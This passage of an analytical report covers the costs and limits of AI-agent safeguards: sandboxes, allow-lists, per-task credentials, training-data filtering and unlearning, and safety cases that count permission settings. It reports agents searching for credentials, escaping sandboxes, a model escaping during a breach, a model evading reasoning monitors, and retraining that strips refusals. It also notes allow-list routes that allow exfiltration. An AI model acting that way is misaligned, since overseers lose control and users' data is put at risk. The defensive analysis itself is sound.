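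None of these measures changes what the agent can access. A developer who finds the company's version of Claude Code too strict may be able to install another agent on the same laptop, with access to the same files and passwords.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits in the operating system apply whatever mode the harness is in. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of such limits, built for a test called Boundary-Bench. The agent runs as an ordinary user who cannot become an administrator, and most of the disk is read-only. All network traffic passes through a proxy, a go-between program that the agent cannot reconfigure. The proxy refuses any address outside a list of 205 entries plus the one that the agent's vendor needs. Every program the agent starts inherits these limits, so a Python script that a broad allow rule lets through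 still can't alter a system folder or contact an unlisted server.

A network allow-list gives less protection than its length suggests, because a single broad entry can cover a huge number of addresses. This list includes every address ending in amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage. When the policy blocked a task's usual source of model files, the researchers fetched identical copies from Amazon's storage. A hijacked agent could probably use the same kind of address to send data to an attacker. The policy also leaves the whole disk readable, so it protects files from changes but not from theft. A sandbox can also have flaws that let agents escape, as OpenAI's test agents did.

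A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that a request is authorised. The service checks it on its own computers, which puts this barrier even further from the agent. If the agent has no credential for the production database, the database refuses its commands in every permission mode. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, points out that this holds however well the agent reasons or evades detection. The database doesn't need to assess whether a command is dangerous, as a classifier would.

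Companies usually give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering everything its role might require. Noyan proposes issuing credentials for each task instead. The agent's role sets an upper limit, a classifier selects the permissions the task needs, and rules forbid dangerous combinations. An agent writing a sales report might get permission to read the customer database but not to change it or send e-mail.

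Noyan has so far produced 600 invented office tasks for testing this design, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needs, but no evidence that the design works. In early versions, the labels broke the imaginary company's role limits 46 times, and revising the tasks and the policy together reduced this to 3. If the limits were wrong that often for an imaginary company, a real one should expect many stalled tasks at first. The classifier is also a weak point, because a user who describes a task misleadingly may get credentials that the real task doesn't need.

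A credential also has to be missing from everywhere the agent can look. One agent in Anthropic's incident log searched files for other credentials. An agent that did the same on a developer's laptop may well find some, and Boundary-Bench leaves the disk readable, so its setup would not prevent the search.

Limiting an agent's credentials stops working when the task itself needs the dangerous access. Grigorev's agent needed permission to delete cloud machines, but only the new ones, so a credential limited to the new site would have saved the database. If a user asks an agent to delete last year's orders from a live database, the company can make the credential expire after an hour and restrict it to one table, but permission to delete last year's orders will usually also cover this year's. The company then needs a backup the agent can't reach, or a person who reads the command carefully.

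### What the limits cost in Boundary-Bench

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 pairs of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a standard test of agents that work by typing commands. They compared three levels of restriction. The open level gave the agent full administrator rights, a writable disk and unrestricted internet access. The middle level removed only the administrator rights, and the strict level also limited disk writes and internet access. Each pair attempted each task three times at each level, for 9,612 scored runs.

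Under the strict policy, every pair's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. A company that chose its model from unrestricted test scores could therefore choose the wrong one for work under the strict policy.

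Some failures were unavoidable because seven tasks had no solution that the policy allowed. Six required the agent to put files in a place that was now read-only, and the seventh needed a file available only from Hugging Face, which was not on the list. The other 82 tasks remained solvable, 50 with the benchmark's own solution and 32 with a new one that the researchers had to write. The table shows how all the runs on these 82 tasks ended.

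| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The disk and network limits account for only the other 1.8, but they made the work more expensive. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, removing administrator rights raised the average cost to 1.75 times the open level, and the strict policy raised it to 2.59 times.

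The extra money mostly went on workarounds. When the policy blocked the usual way of installing a program, agents downloaded its source code and built it themselves, or found a substitute. They almost never gave up. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. These agents were doing honest work within the rules, but their persistence suggests that a blocked agent is likely to find any route a sandbox leaves open.

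Boundary-Bench measures how much restrictions reduce an agent's success at tasks, not how many accidents or attacks they would prevent. It may also overstate the reduction for a well-prepared company. In a few tasks the agent did the work, but the scoring program checked the wrong place for the result. More importantly, the tasks assumed an agent with full control of its machine, while a company could install the necessary tools in advance. On the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked under the restrictions, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance.

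Results also vary for two other systems that Davidovich and colleagues cite. CaMeL, a defense that enforces a fixed security policy, lowered task success by several points and used 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Progent, which restricts tool calls, largely preserved the agents' usefulness.

These figures help explain why organisations choose thin barriers. In a thousand solvable tasks, the strict policy would cause about 74 extra failures. In the earlier hypothetical, an agent with approvals off destroys 0.95 databases per thousand tasks. If the strict policy prevented all of those losses, it would be worth having whenever a lost database costs more than about 78 failed tasks, leaving aside the higher running costs:

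**74 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 78**

A live customer database is surely worth more than that. But if the agent attempted a bad deletion only once in 100,000 tasks, the database would have to be worth more than about 7,800 failed tasks to justify the barrier, and a small firm with good backups might reasonably decline it. An organisation that has never had such an accident can't easily tell which rate applies to it, but it hears about the failed tasks every week in complaints from its developers.

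### Taking the ability out of the model

A developer can also train a model that never learns the dangerous material. This barrier doesn't depend on the person running the model, and it stays in place when somebody downloads the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed that filtering hazardous biology out of training data can take less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They flagged any document containing at least two terms common in research on dangerous biology, then used a small classifier to remove the flagged documents it classified as hazardous. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, over 8% of the total. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored at chance on one form of a biothreat knowledge test and showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects.

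Removing whole documents from the training data also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Scores in most other subjects held up, but those in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell slightly.

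Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but the effect tends not to last. In some studies, retraining on fewer than 100 examples restored the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also found that models treated with the methods that looked best before retraining regained the most knowledge afterward. In the worst case, accuracy on the erased subject rose 28 percentage points from near chance. A low score straight after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

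Newer methods do better, at least against small attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that after retraining on 60 examples, a model with extra protective training answered 36% of questions on a biothreat test correctly. A model with ordinary unlearning scored 63%, and guessing would score 25%.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps (small updates to the weights), they took a step in the opposite direction that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The next table compares their results with those of O'Brien and colleagues and with retraining attacks from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

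| Protection | Model size | Result of retraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, several methods | 8 billion | Over 60% on a biothreat test after about 20 to 66 steps | Rosati and colleagues |
| Filtering | 6.9 billion | Over 60% on the same test after about 126 steps | Rosati and colleagues |
| Filtering | 6.9 billion | Still resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | O'Brien and colleagues |
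| Filtering | 1 billion | Matched an unfiltered model on medical text after 0.10 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 1 billion | The same after 0.15 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering with suppression | 1 billion | The same after 2.09 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |

The two results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model look contradictory. Rosati and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and the model passed 60% after 126 steps only at the highest rate. At the next rate down, it had not reached 60% after 510 steps. The tests may also have measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that a model could guess from the answer choices, after finding that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the full test. They had also stopped training their unfiltered model once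 it scored about 50%. The filtered model scored higher than that after 126 steps of retraining, which suggests that it had partly learned how to take the test.

In the favorable result, the attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, which many attackers could afford. Retraining took twenty times longer with suppression than with filtering alone, but it still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about a hundredth of one percent of the text in the model's original training. The suppressed model remained worse at medical questions even after it caught up at predicting medical text. Before any attack, it was also somewhat worse than the filtered model at general questions and biology. All these models are far smaller than today's leading open-weight models, and Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training.

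An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit-breaking, a later round of training that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, prevented this. But none of the defenses they tested worked when they first retrained the model and then supplied the abstract. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring about single facts than about a capable model that could combine many papers into a plan.

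On a hosted service, this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep hazardous facts in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would bring back a permission switch, but a jailbreak alone wouldn't extract facts that the model had never memorised. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes confining the hazardous knowledge to particular parameters that the developer can then remove, which takes some extra computation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that an alternative to filtering can yield two models, one only for trusted users. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, by contrast, share the same weights.

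Other researchers have tried to make models resist retraining in general. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked the refusals of 21 open-weight models, including five with special protection. The attacks sharply raised harmful compliance in every model while largely preserving its abilities. The researchers also tested seven protective methods on further models, and none held up against the full set of attacks. One method, TAR, slightly improved the worst result, but even before any attack it cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18.

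Rosati and colleagues found a mathematical reason for pessimism about methods that work by slowing retraining. Their own method multiplies certain values inside the model by a large factor and adds layers that compensate, so the answers stay the same but ordinary retraining overshoots and wrecks the model. They then proved that an attacker who understands the trick can undo it by splitting each altered layer into several. If the defender uses a factor of 10,000, splitting a layer into four leaves each piece with a factor of only 10:

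**10,000^(1/4) = 10**

The attacker's model grows in proportion to the number of pieces, while the defender has to multiply the factor many times over to force each additional split. But splitting layers can't supply facts that a filtered model never learned, so an attacker would still need the missing text.

Filtering has practical problems of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and the many languages of internet text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that larger models may need heavier filtering, and that a model might piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents.

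Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that most customers never need, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. It works poorly for hacking because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the coding skills that make a model valuable also help attackers. It is hardly an option for coding agents, since a model that didn't know how to delete a database would be of little use to people who run databases. The strongest practical remedy for these agents is to limit what they can access.

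| Remedy | Who could undo it | How long that would take | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting locked by an administrator | The administrator; a user who installs another tool | Minutes | Requests for exceptions |
| Second approver, delay and alarm | Two people together; anyone with the emergency override | The length of the delay, or seconds with the override | Slower urgent repairs |
| Expiring permission | The user, by renewing it | Seconds | Repeated renewals |
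| Sandbox and network allow-list | An administrator; an agent or attacker who finds a flaw or an open route | Minutes for an administrator; unpredictable for a flaw | In Boundary-Bench, 7 to 18 points of success and 16% to 167% more money |
| Credentials issued for one task | Whoever issues them; an agent that finds another credential | Minutes | Set-up work and stalled tasks; little help where the task needs the access |
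| Unlearning | Anyone with the weights and some relevant text | Probably minutes, for tens of steps | Varies by method; some damage other abilities |
| Filtered training data | Anyone with the weights and the missing text; for some questions, anyone who puts the text in the prompt | From about 126 steps to more than 10,000, depending on the test; seconds with a prompt | Under 1% more computing for the filter in one study; some loss in neighboring subjects |
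| Training that resists alteration | Anyone with the weights and enough skill | Often a short training run | From almost nothing to more than half the score on a general test |

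## Should a safety case count a permission setting as protection?

Once an organisation has locked its settings and limited its agent's access, somebody has to decide whether the result is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. It starts from a main claim, such as "customers can use this agent without serious risk to their data", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release, and that a safety case is one way to do so. A safety case can count a permission setting as protection, but only as a safeguard that somebody might remove, and usually with much less credit than its test results suggest.

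### Inability first, safeguards later

While a model is weak, its developer can rely on an inability argument. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first assesses what a new model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. If the model falls short of certain levels of ability, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches a "critical capability level", Google has to assess the risk that remains with the safeguards working, and a safety case informs that assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process in which a corporate review body must approve the safety case before the model's general release.

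Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows the same order for the risk that an AI system sabotages its developer's work. At first, the developer's case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As models improve, the developer will probably have to add evidence such as internal monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people.

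A permission setting can't support an inability argument, because it doesn't remove the system's ability to act. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in Manual mode, asks it to delete a test database 50 times, and has a person refuse permission each time. The database survives because the person refused, so the company hasn't learned whether the agent could delete it.

OpenAI's framework blurs the distinction between a model that lacks access and one that is only restricted by a setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes claims that OpenAI may use to show it has addressed the danger of a model escaping human control. One is that the model can't cause harm because it lacks the necessary access, "due to containerization and restricted permissions". That claim is fair if the agent has no credential and nobody nearby can give it one. If the restriction is only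 a permission mode, the developer should defend it as a safeguard, with evidence about who can change it and how often they do.

### An example safety case, step by step

Clymer and colleagues worked out in detail how a developer might argue from safeguards. Their hypothetical developer runs an assistant on its own servers, with refusals, classifiers, identity checks and account bans as safeguards. The developer's tests have shown that the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable of doing so. Instead, the developer tries to show that, with the safeguards working, the assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm.

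The developer begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how. In this example, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts must also judge that the assistant couldn't raise the risk above the limit in any other way.

Next, the developer measures how hard the safeguards are to beat. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the assistant to fulfill them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), and plots each tester's fulfilled requests against the hours spent. Nobody loses an account during this test, so the developer adds the time a ban would have taken up, using results from a separate group of testers who try to get around the identity checks. The testers earn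 large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back.

The developer then converts those hours into expected harm. Safeguards in this model slow attackers down, and some give up, but an attack is still possible. The developer therefore needs to estimate how many attempts happen each year, how long attackers will persist, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success would do. The table simplifies the calculation and uses invented numbers. It assumes two attempts a year and a 10% chance of success for anyone who persists long enough.

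| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 365 days | 1% | 0.002 |
| Assistant with safeguards on | 90 days | 5% | 0.010 |
| Assistant with safeguards off | 30 days | 40% | 0.080 |

Some of this risk would exist without the assistant, so the developer subtracts it:

**0.010 − 0.002 = 0.008 added successes a year**

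The developer compares this result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, or one extra success a century, the developer may release the assistant. With the safeguards off, the assistant would add 0.078, nearly eight times the threshold.

Finally, the developer needs a plan for when the safeguards weaken. Testers keep working after the release and search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to use the answers.

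Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody can survey would-be attackers about how long they would keep trying, so those figures have to come from expert judgement. But the method is more useful than a jailbreak score alone, because the developer has to write down each guess. A critic can then change one and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### What a changeable setting does to the argument

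The whole case depends on its final claim that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgement is reasonable for filters on the developer's servers but false for a coding agent's permission mode, since users start a quarter of Claude Code sessions in bypass mode.

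In the invented example, it takes very few such people to overturn the conclusion. Suppose that 3% of attackers have the safeguards off, perhaps because the developer mistakenly approved them for looser access. The added risk is then just over the threshold:

**0.97 × 0.010 + 0.03 × 0.080 − 0.002 ≈ 0.0101**

More hours of testing wouldn't reveal this problem, because testers measure how long it takes to get past a working safeguard, and these attackers don't have to get past one. The 3% is also a share of attackers. It may be much higher than the share of customers with safeguards switched off, because attackers have the strongest reason to look for a way to get them switched off.

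A changeable setting also undermines the timetable for detecting and fixing failures. Testers who watch black markets for jailbreaks won't notice a programmer changing a setting on a laptop. The month allowed for repairs is long enough only because the harm in the example takes weeks of work, but deleting a database takes one command. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

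Their simulated jailbreak, however, suits a permission setting well. It assumes that all the safeguards are gone and measures how long people have to respond. A company can do the same for a setting without having to predict whether anybody will change it.

### Giving the switch no credit

The most cautious approach is to assess the system as if the protection were already off. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, since anyone who downloaded the model could train away its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger version to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

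In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% and left its general abilities intact. Then they trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

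On one biology test that required long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the retraining, it scored higher than human experts. But the retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, on all but one of the in-house biology tests. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

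This is a sound inability argument because it doesn't depend on the refusals, but it may not hold over time. OpenAI used its own best training methods, and nobody can recall the weights if somebody invents better methods. The second question is also easier to satisfy than the first, because every new open model makes the next one look like a smaller advance.

A strict no-credit rule would have kept GPT-6 Astra off the market. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, a level above "High" that none of the company's earlier models had received. OpenAI released Astra two days later because it judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI can reasonably treat the two models differently, since only the company can remove the filters on its own servers. But it planned to give approved defenders fuller use of Astra's hacking skills through its Daybreak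 Blue access tier. For those users, safety depends more on whether OpenAI has approved the right people.

The rule is too blunt for ordinary agents. A coding agent that can delete files would fail it, however good the barriers around it were. A company that locked bypass mode would be rated no better than one that let everybody use it, so the rule would give companies no reason to lock it. But an assessment should still start with the permission setting switched off, because that shows how much the barriers have to prevent.

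### Giving credit at the measured rate

At the other extreme, a developer could claim the full protection measured in its tests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the developer would claim that only 11% get through and that the mode reduces risk ninefold.

But that is the rate for a classifier that is running. As an illustration, suppose that agents make 100 dangerous attempts, 25 of them in bypass mode, and that a classifier catches 89% of the rest:

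**25 + 75 × 0.11 ≈ 33**

About 33 attempts get through, so the real protection is 67%, and the risk falls by a factor of three.

The next table shows how the result changes with the share of dangerous attempts made in bypass mode, which may differ from the share of sessions run in that mode.

| Share of dangerous attempts in bypass mode | Get through with an 89% classifier elsewhere | Get through with a perfect classifier elsewhere |
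|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| 25% | 33 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| 50% | 56 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The first row may be closer to the truth if people use bypass mode mostly on throwaway machines, and the last row may be closer if they use it for their longest and most ambitious tasks. An employer could find out how people use it from its own logs, but not by testing the classifier.

Halving the use of bypass mode would lower the number from 33 to 22, while a classifier that missed half as many commands would lower it to 29. A developer that reports only its catch rate therefore has an incentive to work on the classifier, the less useful of the two improvements.

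The 67% may be generous, because some of the sessions outside bypass mode run in Manual. Suppose 25 of the other 75 attempts happened there, and the people approving them were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who missed 86%. Then about 52 attempts would get through:

**25 + 50 × 0.11 + 25 × 0.86 ≈ 52**

The 89% catch rate may also not apply to the dangerous actions a safety case covers. In the first independent test, auto mode missed 81% of forbidden changes. At that rate, 86 of the 100 attempts in the original example would get through. Anyone who uses the 89% figure in a safety case has to explain why they expect dangerous actions to resemble Anthropic's commands more than the ambiguous requests in that test.

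### Limited credit and the current rules

A middle course is to give a setting some credit, based on how it performs in real use, and to reduce or withdraw that credit if the setting fails certain conditions. Analysts at fuel depots already treat ordinary control systems this way, with a cap on the credit they may claim. For most agents this is the best of the three approaches, because a company gets more credit for locking a setting than for leaving it open. Its drawback is that whether the conditions are met is open to argument, and a developer eager to release a product will tend to find that it has met them all. A test with the setting switched off leaves much less to argue about. The middle course therefore needs a reviewer who doesn't gain from the release.

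The leading developers' frameworks already give safeguards limited credit, though their rules have gaps that affect permission settings. Google assesses a model first without safeguards and then with them. For misuse, however, it requires the second assessment only before external release, so its framework doesn't require a case for how well safeguards restrain its own staff. Google may also consider that other public models are equally capable and poorly protected.

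Anthropic's policy deals more directly with the people who control permission settings. Once AI can do the work of top research teams, the policy calls for a strong argument that even insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. That argument has to cover everyone up to the chief executive, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. A company can also change its own framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

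OpenAI is also revising its rules. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any major reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. If anyone finds a flaw that might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run. This last rule would suit permission settings well, because changing a setting can quickly invalidate a case.

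The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter have to justify to regulators why they consider a model's risks acceptable, including the safety margin they have allowed. They also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which surely include someone switching off a safeguard. The code also expects safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining.

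These rules mainly concern catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A small firm's lost database falls far below that threshold, so the firm has to make its own safety case for the agent it runs. It knows which permission modes its staff use, but it depends on the developer for evidence about the model and the classifier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model that customers could build into their own.

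### What an assessor should ask

An assessor should first find out who can change the setting, whether that is the developer, an administrator, any user or the agent itself. Clymer and colleagues' final claim is plausible only if control is limited to the developer or an administrator, and even then the assessor has to consider dishonest insiders. A developer can test whether an agent will try to get round a setting. OpenAI gave Astra a series of office tasks that began just after the automatic reviewer had refused a command. A model failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak configuration to avoid the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. This is useful evidence about Astra, but OpenAI would need to repeat the test for its next model.

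The assessor also needs to know how often the setting is on in real use. In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full hacking ability, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains. The company believes, from tests it ran afterward, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. A safety case for those products could have been correct, but it would not have applied to the test.

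Logs can supply the missing figure if nobody can edit them unnoticed. Barrett and colleagues warn that attacks on the systems that produce safety evidence can lead to harm in their own right. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore require tamper-proof records of what agents do during training, testing and internal use.

It also matters whether one event could remove several barriers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such an underestimate weakens all three barriers if a company uses the same estimate to decide how strong the sandbox should be, whether to monitor the model and how many approvals to require.

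OpenAI has since tried to remove some shared causes of failure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls designed so that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. But OpenAI's monitoring partly depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning reveals. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. An assessor who counts the model's good behavior and the monitor as two barriers should therefore ask how well the monitor works when the model is behaving badly.

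Speed of detection matters as much as the chance of a change. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, as the one at Hugging Face did, but far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. For fast actions, the assessor should give no credit for detection and look for a backup instead.

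The last question is how bad a single failure could be. The table compares two common kinds of permission switch.

| Question | Bypass mode, on files with a separate backup | A developer's filters, on help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The user, unless the employer has locked it | The developer, including staff who approve exceptions |
| Can anyone measure how often it is on? | Yes, from session logs | Yes for customers, but not for attackers as a group |
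| What could defeat several barriers at once? | One option that also removes the sandbox | Wording that gets past both refusals and classifiers |
| How soon would anyone notice a change? | Often only after the damage | Possibly before an attacker could finish |
| How bad is the worst single failure? | Some hours of lost work | Many deaths |

### A deleted file and a mass-casualty weapon

A weak barrier can be well worth counting when the files have a backup. Suppose restoring the files after each bad deletion takes an hour. In the illustrative example, 100 dangerous attempts would lead to 100 hours of restoration with no barrier and about 33 with the classifier, a saving of about 67 hours. The company can also compare its estimate with the number of deletions that get through. If that number is 50 instead of the expected 33, the company will know within months that its safety case was wrong,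 and it can lock bypass mode.

Nobody can correct a safety case for a mass-casualty weapon in this way, because the first failure may kill thousands of people. The threshold also has to be far lower. Suppose it is one added success in 10,000 years, and that the assistant with its safeguards off would add 0.078 a year, as in the earlier example. The safeguards then have to reduce the risk by a factor of 780:

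**0.078 ÷ 0.0001 = 780**

A barrier that is off for one attacker in a hundred can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 100, however well it works against the other 99. To reduce the risk by a factor of 780, it would have to be off for fewer than about one attacker in 780. No developer could establish that from its logs, because it doesn't know which of its customers are attackers. Most of the reduction has to come from something that doesn't depend on the setting, such as scarce materials or knowledge the model never learned.

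Someone who wants a weapon will look for an account, a customer or a week with the filters off. The share of ordinary sessions with a safeguard off is therefore a fair guide to the risk of accidents, but it may badly understate the danger from attacks.

The slowness of a biological attack helps the defender, and here a switch can earn credit that it couldn't earn for a fast deletion. In the same example, leaving the safeguards off for everyone for a month would add about 0.0065 expected successes, 65 times the yearly limit. If the developer noticed and restored them within an hour, the added risk would be far below the limit:

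**0.078 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.000009**

This assumes that an attacker gains little from asking all their questions in that one hour. Clymer and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a novice can use only a fixed number of answers a day. Such assumptions are plausible for laboratory work, where the next question often depends on how the last experiment went. They are much less plausible for hacking, where an attacker could get a working exploit during an hour of unrestricted access and use it at any time afterward.
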